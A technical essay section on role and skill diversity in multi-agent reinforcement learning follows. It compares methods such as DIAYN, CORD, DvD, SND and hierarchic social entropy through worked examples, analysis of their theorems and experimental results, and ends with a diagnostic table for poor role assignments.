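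*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that, by default, DIAYN discourages two skills from visiting the same state. It suggests offsetting this with an external reward, a curiosity bonus or more structure in the skill variable. Skills can still overlap for a while, as in one of Eysenbach and colleagues' tests, where all the skills went down the same hallway and separated in the room at its end. In a team, however, two roles may have to work in the same place throughout, and a reward like DIAYN's would penalise them for it.

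### Why a fixed distribution worked better than a learned one

In *Variational Intrinsic Control*, Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016) had proposed learning the skill distribution too. Their method, VIC, maximises the mutual information between a skill and the state in which it ends. VIC also makes a skill more likely to be chosen in future when it earns a high reward for being recognisable.

When skills no longer change, there is a good reason to draw them with unequal probabilities. Gregor and colleagues give an example in which one skill leads to one place and two other skills both lead to another. Drawing the three skills uniformly gives 0.637 nats of information between skill and destination. Drawing the first skill half the time raises this to 0.693 nats, the maximum for two places.

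The trouble comes when the skills are still improving. For a given set of skills, Eysenbach and colleagues derive the update

p(z) ∝ exp(E[log q(z|s)]).

If q is accurate, this multiplies each skill's current probability by exp(D(p(s|z)‖p(s))), then rescales the results to sum to 1. The more a skill's states differ from the average, the more its probability grows.

Suppose there are 50 equally likely skills. Four of them each visit a separate area, while the other 46 all visit the same one. An update then raises the probability of each of the four to 20% and splits the remaining 20% evenly among the other 46. This improves the objective, because the mutual information rises from 0.390 to 1.609 nats. But each of the 46 now gets 0.43% of the training episodes instead of 2%. The effective number of skills, which Eysenbach and colleagues define as exp(H(Z)), falls from 50 to about 10.8.

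Eysenbach and colleagues call this the Matthew effect. The skills that are already distinct get most of the practice, so only they improve. They compared fixed and learned distributions over 50 skills in three simulated control tasks, with three random seeds each. Learning the distribution reduced the effective number of skills about tenfold. In 600 imitation tests, skills trained with a learned distribution also followed the target trajectories less closely than DIAYN's skills did.

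The version that the DIAYN paper labels VIC is DIAYN with a learned p(z). The original VIC differs in other ways, such as trying to recognise a skill only from its final state. Gregor and colleagues also allowed for a fixed distribution, and used a uniform one over 30 skills in a grid world. The comparison is therefore good evidence against learning the distribution while skills are developing, but it does not test the original VIC as a whole.

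Later work mostly fits this conclusion. *Intrinsically motivated option learning* (2022) reports that methods with a fixed uniform distribution were relatively successful on difficult continuous control tasks. It also gives another reason VIC is unstable: its reward depends on two estimates that are still changing during training.

A cooperative task usually makes some roles more useful than others, whereas DIAYN has no task reward and so no basis for preferring one skill to another. MAVEN, which has a task reward, did worse with uniform draws than with learned ones. One way to reconcile the DIAYN and MAVEN results is to train the skills under uniform draws and learn afterwards when to use each. Eysenbach and colleagues do this for longer tasks by training a second policy to choose among the finished skills. CORD instead learns the roles and their assignment at the same time.

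### How CORD assigns roles

CORD is meant for teams whose members change. Agents that always train together can come to rely on one another's habits and then fail with new partners. Matsuyama and colleagues start with the objective of maximising H(P(c)), the entropy of the role distribution, but expect this not to be enough on its own because a good assignment depends on what the other agents are doing. In their example of robots on a building site, if hard rock delays the excavators, some of the transport robots should switch to clearing debris.

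A central controller assigns the roles as follows:

1. For each agent i, it encodes the agent's own observation and the observations of the whole team as a vector qᵢ.
2. It encodes every other agent j's observation, previous action and previous role as two vectors, a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ.
3. It combines the values into an influence vector, Īᵢ = Σ αⱼvⱼ. The weight αⱼ is larger when qᵢ and kⱼ match more closely, and the weights add up to 1.
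4. From qᵢ and Īᵢ, it computes the mean and variance of a Gaussian distribution, P(cᵢ|Īᵢ,qᵢ), from which the agent's role cᵢ comes.

Each agent's action values then depend on its role and local observations, and a mixing network like QMIX's combines these values. The controller assigns all the current roles at once, so one agent's current role cannot depend on another's. It therefore uses the previous actions and roles instead.

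Matsuyama and colleagues then split the role entropy into two parts:

H(c|q) = I(c;Ī|q) + H(c|Ī,q).

The first part measures how much the other agents' influence affects the roles. The second, which Matsuyama and colleagues call role heterogeneity, is the uncertainty about the roles that remains when that influence is known. CORD turns each part into an intrinsic reward.

For the first part, it compares each agent's role distribution with the one the controller would produce if a constant vector I₀ replaced the influence vector:

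r_c = Σᵢ D(P(cᵢ|Īᵢ,qᵢ) ‖ P(cᵢ|I₀,qᵢ)),

averaged over the sampled trajectories.

For the second part, CORD builds a matrix A of similarities between agents:

Aᵢⱼ = exp(−dᵢⱼ),

where dᵢⱼ is the KL divergence from agent i's role distribution to agent j's, plus the divergence in the other direction. Two identical distributions have a similarity of 1, and two very different ones have a similarity close to 0. According to the theorem behind CORD, H(c|Ī,q) = β log|A| + C, where β and C are constants. The reward omits the logarithm:

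r_d = |A|.

The team learns from

r = r_task + λ_c r_c + λ_d r_d.

Both weights are 0.001 in the particle environments and 0.0025 in StarCraft.

### Which steps the theorem supports

The equation that splits H(c|q) is the chain rule for entropy, a rearrangement of the definition of conditional mutual information. It holds for any role distribution with finite entropy and doesn't require Gaussian distributions or a theory of how agents influence one another. Matsuyama and colleagues describe their causal assumptions as constraints on the entropy. These assumptions limit what a role can depend on, but unlike the reward requirements in the two-drone table, they don't set a requirement for the task.

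The two parts also trade off when their total is fixed. Suppose drone 1 keeps its role, A or B with equal probability, and the controller chooses drone 2's role. If it always picks the opposite of drone 1's role, the influence part is 1 bit and the remaining entropy is 0. If it tosses a coin, the influence part is 0 and the remaining entropy is 1 bit. The total is 1 bit either way, but only the first rule avoids duplicates. Both parts can increase only if the total does, and continuous roles can raise the total simply by spreading out.

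The reward r_c is the sum of one divergence per agent. The proof of this step, Lemma A.1, treats the agents' roles as independent, because it writes the joint role distribution as a product of separate distributions, both before and after the influence vectors are known.

This fails when the roles are coordinated. Suppose both drones' influence vectors contain the same random bit, and the controller uses it to send the drones to opposite fires. Only two pairs of roles are possible, so the influence vectors carry 1 bit of information about the pair. They also carry 1 bit about each drone's own role, so the sum over agents counts the same bit twice and comes to 2 bits.

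Lemma A.2 treats the similarity matrix A as the covariance matrix of the agents' roles and substitutes it into the formula for the entropy of a Gaussian. But independent roles have a covariance of 0, whereas exp(−dᵢⱼ) is positive however different two role distributions are. The two lemmas are therefore compatible only in the limit where the distributions are infinitely far apart.

Similarity also differs from covariance. The next table compares the true entropy of two independent Gaussian roles with the determinant that CORD would compute for them.

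| Means of the two roles | Variance of each role | True joint entropy in nats | Determinant of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 and +1 | 1 | 2.838 | 0 |
| +1 and −1 | 1 | 2.838 | 0.9997 |
| +1 and −1 | 4 | 4.224 | 0.865 |
| +1 and −1 | 0.1 | 0.535 | 1.000 |

The determinant measures how well separated the role distributions are, which may be worth rewarding but is a different aim from maximising entropy. Moving the means of the two distributions apart raises the determinant from 0 to almost 1 without changing the entropy. Widening both distributions raises the entropy but lowers the determinant.

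**The constant vector.** The exact mutual information compares an agent's role distribution with its average over all the influence vectors that could have occurred. Matsuyama and colleagues write this average with the "do" notation for interventions from causal inference, and then replace it with the constant I₀. For each agent, the expected divergence becomes

I(cᵢ;Īᵢ|qᵢ) + E[D(P(cᵢ|qᵢ) ‖ P(cᵢ|I₀,qᵢ))].

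The extra term is never negative, so each agent's part of the reward is an upper bound on the information and can overstate it. Suppose the influence vector is the same in every situation and gives a role a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, while I₀ would give it a mean of 0 and the same variance. The other agents then provide no information about the role, but the agent's part of the reward is still 0.5 nats.

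Matsuyama and colleagues use the determinant |A| instead of log|A| because |A| lies between 0 and 1, whereas log|A| has no lower limit. They justify the change by the logarithm's concavity, but the property they need is that the logarithm always increases, so the single assignment with the highest determinant also has the highest log-determinant.

Learning, however, maximises an average over many situations, and the average determinant and average log-determinant can rank controllers differently because the logarithm penalises occasional near-duplicates far more heavily. Suppose one controller always produces a determinant of 0.5, while another produces 0.01 half the time and 1 the other half. The second has a slightly higher average determinant (0.505 against 0.5) but a much lower average logarithm (−2.303 against −0.693).

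CORD trains all its networks, including the controller, to predict values accurately. Its published loss has no separate term that makes the controller increase the rewards r_c or r_d. These rewards act less directly, by raising the predicted value of actions that lead to situations where they are high.

Only the chain rule therefore holds in general, while the sum over agents holds if their roles are independent. The similarity matrix, constant vector, determinant and weights are design choices motivated by entropy, and the evidence for them has to come from experiments.

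### Results with familiar and unfamiliar partners

Matsuyama and colleagues ran their ablations on resource collection, a particle environment in which agents carry three kinds of resources home, one at a time, and intercept invaders. They trained on teams of two to four agents and tested generalisation on teams of five and six. In these tests, the trained policy controlled either the whole team or only part of it, with the rest made up of built-in agents that had not appeared in training.

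The experiments compared full CORD with a version that drew roles uniformly at random and a version without the intrinsic rewards. The mean episode rewards over five seeds were:

| Test | Uniform random roles | CORD without intrinsic rewards | Full CORD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tasks | 68.89 | 115.48 | 138.52 |
| Larger team of 5 | 118.38 | 176.12 | 183.37 |
| Larger team of 6 | 140.10 | 202.08 | 210.53 |
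| Unfamiliar partners, team of 5 | 110.01 | 92.99 | 139.16 |
| Unfamiliar partners, team of 6 | 132.78 | 113.02 | 166.33 |

Uniform random roles have the highest possible entropy but did worst in training and in the larger teams. This fits the two-drone table, where maximising entropy with no task requirement made the drones duplicate each other half the time.

With unfamiliar partners, however, random roles did better than CORD without its intrinsic rewards. Matsuyama and colleagues take this as a sign that the maximum entropy principle may help with such partners. Agents whose teammates keep receiving random roles meet a wider range of behaviour in training, which may stop them from relying on particular habits, but the ablation does not test this explanation.

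The intrinsic rewards also made the most difference with unfamiliar partners, raising the result by about 50% in teams of five and 47% in teams of six. When the trained policy controlled every agent in larger teams, the gain was only about 4%, less than the standard deviation across seeds without the rewards. The results therefore support using the rewards mainly to prepare agents for new partners.

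No experiment separates the effects of r_c and r_d. In resource collection, an episode lasts 145 steps, so the diversity reward can add at most 0.001 × 145 = 0.145 to a typical training total of 138.52. The influence reward has no upper bound, because a KL divergence can be arbitrarily large. The influence reward may account for most of the effect, but establishing that would require a test that removes each reward in turn.

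The most informative comparison is with COPA, in which a central coach also uses global information to guide the agents. In resource collection with unfamiliar partners, CORD's reward was 7% higher than COPA's 130.02 in teams of five and 11% higher than COPA's 149.86 in teams of six. The lead was much larger in a navigation task where four agents had to cover four landmarks. CORD's mean reward with unfamiliar partners was −114.21, and the next best was COPA's, at −285.21.

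In StarCraft, Matsuyama and colleagues trained on teams of three to seven units and ran 12 generalisation tests. Eight used teams of two or eight units, and four used teams of five with unfamiliar partners. CORD had the best win rate in five of the eight tests with new team sizes and three of the four with unfamiliar partners, often by a small margin. With two units of mixed types, it won 69.6% of battles in one scenario, compared with 66.0% for COPA, and 28.8% in another, compared with 25.4% for the best rival. The four tests in which another method won all used teams whose units were always or often of a single type.

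### What the controller has to know

CORD's controller periodically needs the whole team's observations during execution, while most of the role methods discussed so far use such information only in training. Matsuyama and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and describe it as a trade-off between generalisation and decentralisation. They also say that some rivals generalise less well because they cannot use global information, so part of CORD's lead over those rivals may come from the controller's access to this information rather than from the entropy objective.

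A controller with access to the whole team can still assign duplicate roles. If two drones have identical observations and no previous roles, the controller computes the same distribution for both, and separate draws can send them to the same fire. From the next assignment on, the influence vectors include each drone's previous role, which the controller can use to separate them. In the original problem, though, each drone has to choose once without hearing from the other, and CORD cannot run without a channel from the drones to the controller.

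## Preventing duplicate and meaningless roles

Even a controller that sees the whole team needs an objective that distinguishes good sets of roles from bad ones. Redundant roles have different labels or codes but produce the same behaviour, so the team has fewer specialists than it seems to. Incoherent roles produce different behaviours, but the differences are unstable or don't divide the task usefully. A designer has to check for both problems, because an objective term that removes duplicates can do so by creating meaningless differences.

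### Why average distance can favour duplicates

Rewarding the average distance between roles can favor duplicate roles over distinct ones. Suppose four agents have Gaussian roles with a variance of 1 and means between 0 and 3 on a line. If the means are 0, 1, 2 and 3, the six pairwise distances average about 1.67. If two agents are at 0 and two are at 3, four of the distances are 3 and the other two are 0, so the average rises to 2 even though the team has only two distinct roles.

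Learning can reach this arrangement in small steps. When the agent at 1 moves slightly left, it gets closer to one teammate and further from two, so the total distance rises. It keeps moving until it reaches the teammate at 0. The agent at 2 moves right for the same reason. Squaring the distances favors duplicates even more, giving them a score of 36 compared with 20 for even spacing.

*Effective Diversity in Population Based Reinforcement Learning* (Parker-Holder, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2020) describes the same problem in populations of policies. These policies attempt the task separately rather than as a team, but the geometry is the same. In one example, a small decision problem has five optimal policies, each a pair of moves: (−1,−1), (−1,1), (0,0), (1,−1) and (1,1). The pairwise distances between them total 19.3. Replacing (0,0) with a second copy of (1,1) raises the total to 20.5,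 so maximizing average distance would lose one of the five solutions.

If a population has split into a few clusters of near-identical policies, moving the clusters apart can raise the average distance between policies as far as the space allows without adding any new behaviours.

### Rewarding volume instead of distance

Parker-Holder and colleagues replace the average distance with a determinant. They put the similarity of every pair of policies into a matrix, with 1 for identical policies and values near 0 for very different ones. If each policy is represented as an arrow, with similar policies pointing in similar directions, the determinant is the squared volume of the box the arrows span. Two identical policies make the box flat, so the determinant is 0 however different the other policies are.

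CORD applies the same idea to role distributions. For two Gaussians with variance 1, the KL divergences in the two directions sum to the squared distance between the means, so the similarity is exp(−squared distance). The determinant is then 0 for the two pairs of duplicates and about 0.62 for even spacing, so it reverses the ranking by average distance.

The determinant also levels off. For two roles whose means are Δ apart, it equals

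1 − exp(−2Δ²).

The table gives its value at several separations, along with its slope and the slope of its logarithm. The slopes indicate how strongly each version pushes the roles further apart.

| Distance Δ | Determinant | Slope of the determinant | Slope of its logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.020 | 0.39 | 19.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.393 | 1.21 | 3.08 |
| 1 | 0.865 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.9997 | 0.003 | 0.003 |

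The determinant barely increases once roles are more than about 2 apart, so a team cannot make up for a duplicate by moving another role very far away. Near 0, however, the plain determinant gives little incentive to separate roles, although they most need separating there. The effect is extreme with four roles. If they are spaced 0.1 apart on a line, the determinant is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ and its slope is also tiny, so agents that start out alike would get almost no push to separate.

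The logarithm separates roles most strongly when they are close, and Parker-Holder and colleagues derive its gradient for use in training. The drawback is that the logarithm has no lower limit.

The distance between two roles here also depends on how wide their distributions are. Two roles with means 0.2 apart and a standard deviation of 0.1 have the same determinant, 0.9997, as two roles with means 2 apart and a standard deviation of 1. A network can therefore raise CORD's reward by narrowing its role distributions, without moving them apart or changing what any agent does. Parker-Holder and colleagues avoid this loophole by comparing the actions that policies take in 20 sampled states.

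They overstate one argument for the determinant by writing that it will be low whenever the policies can be described as combinations of fewer basic ones, even if every pair is far apart. This is true if similarity is a simple inner product, but not for the exponential similarity they use in most experiments. The four evenly spaced roles lie on a line and still have a determinant of 0.62, and spacing them further apart would bring it close to 1.

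### What the population experiments support

This method, Diversity via Determinants (DvD), trains the population to maximise the sum of the policies' rewards plus λ times the determinant. Because the determinant never exceeds 1, diversity can add at most λ to the objective. Suppose a finite problem has at least as many distinct optimal policies as the population has members, and every other policy earns less by some fixed margin. Parker-Holder and colleagues prove that if λ is below this margin, only a population of distinct optimal policies maximises the objective. The condition on the number of optimal policies matters for teams, where several agents may need to do the same thing.

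In one experiment, a point had to go round a wall to reach its goal. With populations of five, DvD solved the task in all ten runs. Neither evolution strategies (a method that learns from random changes to the policy) nor a version that rewards average distance got past the wall. On the simulated Humanoid robot, DvD's median best score over seven runs was 6,091, compared with 5,654 for five policies without a diversity term and 5,727 for a single policy. Standing still earns about 5,000, so the gain reflects better movement.

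The methods in these comparisons differ in several ways. The average-distance method updated its policies one at a time and kept a fixed weight on diversity, while DvD updated them together and adjusted the weight. DvD still did well with a fixed weight, so its advantage may come from the determinant, the joint update, or both. The results support using the two together but do not show how much each contributes.

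### Partial credit for partial duplication

A determinant of 0 says only that at least one duplicate exists. It gives the same score to four identical agents and to two pairs, although the second team has twice as many roles. *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* (2021) lists an alternative, expected cardinality. This is the average size of a subset drawn at random in a way that favours dissimilar members. It equals

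Σ λₖ/(1 + λₖ),

where the λₖ are now the eigenvalues of the similarity matrix. For four agents it is 0.80 if all are identical and 1.33 if they form two distant pairs. Even spacing from 0 to 3 gives 1.89, and four completely dissimilar roles give the maximum of 2. A team therefore gets some credit for each duplicate it removes.

Another approach is to reward each agent for what it adds to the team. Aydeniz, Loftin and Tumer (2026), in *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration*, start from exploration bonuses that compare an agent's observation only with its own past. Two drones that search the same field earn as much from such a bonus as two drones that search different fields. The proposed reward compares two likelihoods, both conditional on what the teammates observe:

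log p(oᵢ | others) − log p(õᵢ | others).

Here oᵢ is the agent's actual observation and õᵢ is its previous one, which stands in for what the agent would have observed had it done nothing. In continuous tasks with rare rewards, agents learned faster with this term, and combining it with the individual bonus worked even better.

However, the published algorithm negates this difference before smoothing it into a positive reward. The agents in the experiments therefore received more reward when their observation was less likely than the stand-in, the opposite of what the formula rewards. A designer who wants to reproduce the results should follow the algorithm rather than the formula.

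### System Neural Diversity

The measures so far can serve as training rewards. A designer also needs a way to describe the team that training has produced. Bettini and colleagues define System Neural Diversity (SND) for this purpose. It starts from the distance between two agents' policies:

d(i,j) = the average over observations o of W₂(πᵢ(o), πⱼ(o)).

Both agents get the same observation, so the comparison shows how differently they would act in the same situation. The observations come from running the team in its environment, because a policy may behave arbitrarily in situations it has never met. SND is the average of these distances over all pairs of the n agents:

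SND = 2/(n(n−1)) × Σ d(i,j), with the sum over pairs i < j.

W₂ is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must be moved, at minimum, to turn one distribution into the other. For two Gaussians with the same variance, it is the distance between their means. The KL divergence between the same Gaussians would grow without limit as the variance shrank, even if the means stayed fixed. SND therefore lacks the loophole in CORD's similarity, which can be exploited by narrowing the distributions.

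Bettini and colleagues present SND as a measure of redundancy. They prove this for n agents that form n_c equal clusters, where agents in the same cluster behave identically and agents in different clusters are always x apart. In that case

SND = x · n(n_c − 1) / (n_c(n − 1)).

SND falls as agents join existing clusters and rises as the number of clusters grows. In a navigation task with two goals, the measured SND was 1.49 for two agents, 0.98 for four, 0.85 for six and 0.81 for eight. The decline flattens because SND with two clusters cannot fall below x/2, however many copies the team contains.

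The proof does not cover clusters at unequal distances, where SND can be higher when agents duplicate roles. If the four Gaussian roles are treated as action distributions, SND is 2 for two identical pairs but only 1.67 for four evenly spaced roles. Maximising SND therefore does not prevent duplicates, although a fall in SND can reveal that extra agents are copying others.

SND also doesn't show which agents are duplicates. Two pairs of identical agents, with a distance of 3 between the pairs, have an SND of 2, and so do four agents that are all 2 apart from one another. The table of pairwise distances distinguishes these cases because duplicates have entries near 0. When Bettini and colleagues trained four agents and gave two or more of them the same goal, those agents learned almost the same policy, and the distances between them dropped. When all the agents had the same goal, SND approached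 0, which the researchers interpreted as a sign that the team should share its parameters.

### Entropy at every scale

*Hierarchic Social Entropy* (Balch, 2000) had addressed the same measurement problem for robot teams. If the robots fall into clear types, the entropy of the proportions of each type is a natural measure of diversity. A team with three robots of one type and one of another has an entropy of 0.811 bits, and a team of four different robots has 2 bits. But this measure requires deciding how different two robots must be to count as separate types, and it ignores how different the types are from each other.

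Balch's solution is to use every possible threshold. At a threshold h, robots belong to the same cluster if they are all within h of one another. The entropy of the cluster sizes is H(h), and hierarchic social entropy is the area under its curve:

S = ∫ H(h) dh.

For the two pairs at 0 and 3, there are two equal clusters until h reaches 3, so S = 3 × 1 = 3. For even spacing, the calculation has three parts:

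- From 0 to 1, each agent is its own cluster, and the entropy is 2 bits.
- From 1 to 2, the clusters are {0,1}, {1,2} and {2,3}, and the entropy is 1.58 bits.
- From 2 to 3, the clusters are {0,1,2} and {1,2,3}, and the entropy is 1 bit.

The total is 4.58, so hierarchic social entropy correctly ranks even spacing above duplicates.

This ranking depends on Balch's rule that a robot can belong to several clusters. Under a common alternative, a chain of close neighbours merges into one cluster. All four evenly spaced agents would then merge at h = 1 and score 2, below the duplicates' score of 3.

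| Measure | All four at 0 | Two at 0 and two at 3 | At 0, 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of distances | 0 | 12 | 10 |
| SND | 0 | 2 | 1.67 |
| Determinant | 0 | 0 | 0.62 |
| Expected cardinality | 0.80 | 1.33 | 1.89 |
| Hierarchic social entropy | 0 | 3 | 4.58 |

Hierarchic social entropy depends on the proportion of agents in each cluster, so it cannot distinguish a team with one agent of each of two types from a team with fifty of each. In the two-goal navigation task, it rose from 1.49 to 1.91 as the team grew from two agents to eight, because agents with the same goal behaved similarly but not identically. It also grows as a team gains specialists. When each agent had a separate goal, it rose from 1.51 for two agents to 5.21 for eight, while SND stayed between about 1.4 and 1.5. SND is therefore better for comparing teams of different sizes, and hierarchic social entropy is better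 for assessing how many kinds of behaviour a team has.

Balch also gives a worked example in which two robots are a distance x apart and a third is either 2x or 4x from both. The printed scores of 2.396x and 4.018x are slightly too low because they use 0.811 bits as the entropy of a two-to-one split, which is actually 0.918 bits. The correct scores are 2.503x and 4.340x. The conclusion still holds, since the more spread-out group has the higher score at every scale.

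### Differences too small to matter

Removing duplicates does not make the remaining differences useful. Suppose a drone has two equally likely roles and flies to a different place in each. If an observer can always tell the places apart, the mutual information between role and destination is ln 2, or 0.693 nats, whether the places are 10 metres or 1 centimetre apart.

Mutual information stays the same under any reversible transformation of the variables, including a change of scale. An agent can therefore maximise it in many ways, and learning tends to find the easiest. *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2022) shows this on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, where DIAYN and a related method called DADS learned to hold different poses on the spot instead of walking in different directions.

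The variational bound explains why. Let z be the skill, and let φ be a learned function that turns a state into a vector. If a network guesses the skill from the change in φ between the first state s₀ and the last state s_T, with a Gaussian error of variance 1, the bound is, up to a constant,

E[(φ(s_T) − φ(s₀))ᵀz] − ½E‖φ(s_T) − φ(s₀)‖².

The first part rewards movement in the direction that z specifies. The second penalises large changes in φ, so the best change has about the same size as z. But φ doesn't have to reflect real distances. The network can map a movement of 1 centimetre to a change of that size, and the robot then gets no more reward for moving further.

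Park and colleagues' method, LSD, keeps the first part, drops the second and adds the constraint

‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖ for all states x and y.

Now φ can change by no more than the state does. Suppose the two roles have codes +1 and −1, and the drone flies the same distance under each role but in opposite directions. The objective can reach 5 if the destinations are 10 metres apart, but only 0.005 if they are 1 centimetre apart.

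In eight runs of each experiment, LSD's skills covered more ground on Ant and Humanoid than those of all six comparison methods, including versions given hand-picked position information. With 16 discrete skills on Ant, LSD learned five ways of travelling, six rotations, three poses and two flips. *METRA* (2023) is a later distance-based method.

Distance-based objectives can still produce duplicates if the designer chooses the role codes badly. Suppose two roles have the codes (1,0) and (0,1). If both travel to the same distant place, φ can increase in both coordinates, and both roles earn a reward. With codes (1,−1) and (−1,1), one role loses as much as the other gains from a shared destination, so their average reward is zero. Park and colleagues therefore use codes that average to zero.

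Large differences between roles are also not guaranteed to be useful. Two defenders may need to cover neighbouring zones, and an objective that rewards distance alone would send them to opposite ends of the pitch. The result also depends on the units of the state. A metre of movement and a point of health are not comparable until the designer rescales them, and Park and colleagues note that distances between camera images may mean little. Their experiments trained single agents without a task reward. In a team, the task reward is needed to determine which large differences are useful.

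### Which skills mutual information can find

*The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that maximising mutual information also limits how many distinct skills an agent can learn. It describes each policy by the share of time the agent spends in each state. The possible descriptions form a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, and policies that maximise a reward lie at its corners. If the designer asks for more skills than this limit, some will be copies.

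For example, if an observer can see only whether a drone is at A or at B, one skill for each place already gives the maximum of 1 bit of information, so any further skill can at best duplicate one of them.

The objective can also remove useful skills. Suppose a third role shuttles between A and B and spends half its time at each. If all three roles are used equally often, the information between role and place falls from 0.693 to 0.462 nats, because seeing the drone at A no longer identifies its role. The objective would turn the shuttle into a copy of another role. An observer of whole trajectories could recognise the shuttle, and the information would rise to ln 3, or 1.099 nats. A designer can therefore change which roles the term favours by changing what the observer sees.

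The same paper also shows that the skills found using mutual information minimise regret, the shortfall from the best possible reward, when the future task is unknown and a particular procedure adapts the skills to it. A designer of a cooperative team usually knows the task in advance, so this guarantee gives little indication of whether the roles suit it.

### Classifier shortcuts

A classifier trained to predict an agent's role will use whatever evidence makes the role easiest to predict. On Ant, it can use the joint angles. In a team, it may use something that the role did not cause. For example, if a StarCraft method assigns roles by unit type and the observation includes the type, the classifier can identify every role before the agents move. The information term is then already near its maximum and gives the agents no reason to act differently.

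One remedy is to restrict the classifier's input. Experimenters often give it only a robot's horizontal position, which makes the robot travel. Park and colleagues point out that somebody has to pick the relevant variables by hand, and that the agent then neglects every other kind of skill.

*Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) describes a more selective approach, DUSDi. It rewards mutual information between a skill and the variables the skill should control, and penalises mutual information between the skill and all other variables. A water-carrying role, for example, might have to affect the water level at a fire without affecting the drone's route or altitude. The designer still has to divide up the variables, and penalising effects on the route would be a mistake if a good carrier needs a different route.

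A designer can simply test a team's role classifier by running it on the first observation of an episode. If it already identifies the roles, it is using information other than their effects. The designer can then remove that information from the input or condition on the current observation, as in ROMA's stated objective. R3DM's policy reward uses no classifier and instead measures whether a teammate's role would change the agent's actions.

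### Roles that change too fast

Even when a role fully determines an agent's action at each step, the agent may make little progress if its role changes too often. Suppose a drone starts halfway between two fires, ten steps from each. Role A always moves it one step towards fire A, and role B one step towards fire B. If the drone keeps the same role for the whole episode, it reaches a fire after ten steps. If it chooses its role by a fair coin flip at every step, the chance that all ten moves go the same way is 1 in 512.

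An information term does not discourage a drone from switching roles at random. At any single step, the role carries 1 bit of information about the move, whether the drone switches roles or keeps the same one. Over the whole episode, the sequence of roles carries 10 bits about the path if the role changes at random, but only 1 bit if it stays fixed. Maximising the mutual information between the role sequence and the trajectory would therefore favour random switching.

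Keeping each role for several steps, as RODE does, removes the incentive to keep switching roles. ROMA's identifiability loss penalises unexpected role changes. Both methods make agents slower to adapt when the situation changes suddenly, but a designer can reduce this delay by letting particular events trigger a role change.

Roles can also be unstable from one training update to the next. When each policy in a population moves away from the others' current behaviour, the policies can cycle through behaviours without settling. Parker-Holder and colleagues observed that a method based on average distance often did well early in training, then replaced successful behaviour with novel behaviour. It failed to learn any of four standard movement tasks where diversity was of little use, while DvD lost little compared with training for reward alone. Updating all the policies together lets the objective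 account for how each one is changing.

### When sharing a role is right

The determinant has the opposite fault to average distance because it penalizes every shared role. Suppose four agents have three jobs to do, and two of the agents should do the same job. If those two have the same role, the determinant is 0, however different the three jobs are.

The team can avoid this penalty without dividing the work any differently. Suppose the three roles are at 0, 2 and 4 with a variance of 1, and the fourth agent shares the role at 4. Moving the fourth agent's role to 4.5 raises the determinant from 0 to 0.39. If the policy responds to 4 and 4.5 in the same way, the reward has led the team to replace a sensible shared role with a redundant one.

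CORD's weakest results come from teams in which sharing roles may have been the right choice. The table compares CORD's win rates with those of the best competing method in three StarCraft tests with new team sizes.

| Team | CORD | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| 2 units, always of one type | 59.3% | ALMA, 80.9% |
| 8 units, always of one type | 65.5% | ALMA, 79.1% |
| 2 units, often of one type | 54.3% | COPA, 58.3% |

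Matsuyama and colleagues suggest that CORD may have overemphasized role diversity in teams that did not need it. ALMA divides a task into subtasks and assigns agents to them, but in these experiments it used only one subtask. It therefore did not divide labour among subtasks, which they regard as a large advantage in uniform teams.

The explanation is plausible but untested. Testing it would require removing the diversity reward on these maps and checking whether the win rate recovers. The diversity reward is small, so CORD's influence reward or architecture could also be responsible. CORD's win in another two-unit test fits the explanation poorly, because that test mixes two unit types instead of three, so teams of a single type should be at least as common. Units of the same type may also need different roles, as ROMA's identical marines did.

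Other evidence suggests that too much diversity can hurt performance. Parker-Holder and colleagues tested populations on a task with two good solutions, running forwards and running backwards. A population of three learned both, but a population of five did worse.

*Rethinking Policy Diversity in Ensemble Policy Gradient in Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (Shitanda, Omura and colleagues, 2026) identifies one way diversity can slow learning. In its setting, a leader policy learns partly from data that follower policies collect. Each sample is weighted by how much more or less likely the leader was than the follower to take the same action. If a follower behaves very differently from the leader, a few samples get most of the weight and the rest contribute almost nothing.

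The remedy keeps policies from becoming too different or too similar. A KL constraint keeps each follower near the leader, and a reward based on a classifier that predicts which policy acted discourages followers from becoming alike. This combination learned faster and performed better than earlier methods on robot tasks such as manipulating objects with a simulated hand. Shitanda and colleagues studied separate attempts at a task, not teammates, so the result applies to role methods only by analogy. The analogy is closest when agents with different roles learn from one another's experience.

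The need for diversity can also vary within an episode. Bettini and colleagues measured SND in a task where a large and a small robot must use different gaps in a wall. The robots have to behave differently only while they line up with the gaps, and SND fell during training as they learned this. A reward for constant diversity would have discouraged that improvement.

A designer can avoid penalising shared roles by computing the determinant over the kinds of role instead of over the agents. With three kinds of role, the term would require three different behaviours, but any number of agents could adopt each one. The task reward would then determine how many agents each job needs. RODE's roles can already be shared in this way. Amir and colleagues prove that the heterogeneity gain is 0 for many reward functions, and in those cases even this milder term cannot raise the best possible reward.

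### Diagnosing a bad set of roles

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance is high, but some pairs of agents behave identically | The objective rewards distance and pushes roles to the extremes | Inspect every pairwise distance; use a determinant or expected cardinality |
| The determinant stays near 0 from the start of training | All the roles began close together, where the determinant is almost flat | Use its logarithm with a lower limit, or expected cardinality |
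| The determinant is near 1, but agents act alike | Role distributions became narrow, or the policy ignores the role | Compare actions instead of role codes; use the Wasserstein distance |
| A classifier identifies roles easily, but their effects are tiny | Mutual information does not depend on the size of a difference | Add a distance-based term over variables that matter to the task |
| A classifier identifies roles before the agents act | It reads an index, unit type or other shortcut | Remove that input or condition on it |
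| All roles travel to the same distant place | The role codes do not average to zero | Centre the codes |
| Agents change roles at almost every step and finish nothing | The method redraws roles too often | Hold roles for several steps or penalise unpredictable changes |
| Agents keep exchanging behaviours between training updates | Each agent moves away from the others' current behaviour | Update the agents jointly |
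| The diversity term lowers reward in a uniform team | It penalises agents for rightly sharing a role | Check the heterogeneity gain; apply the term to kinds of role instead of agents |

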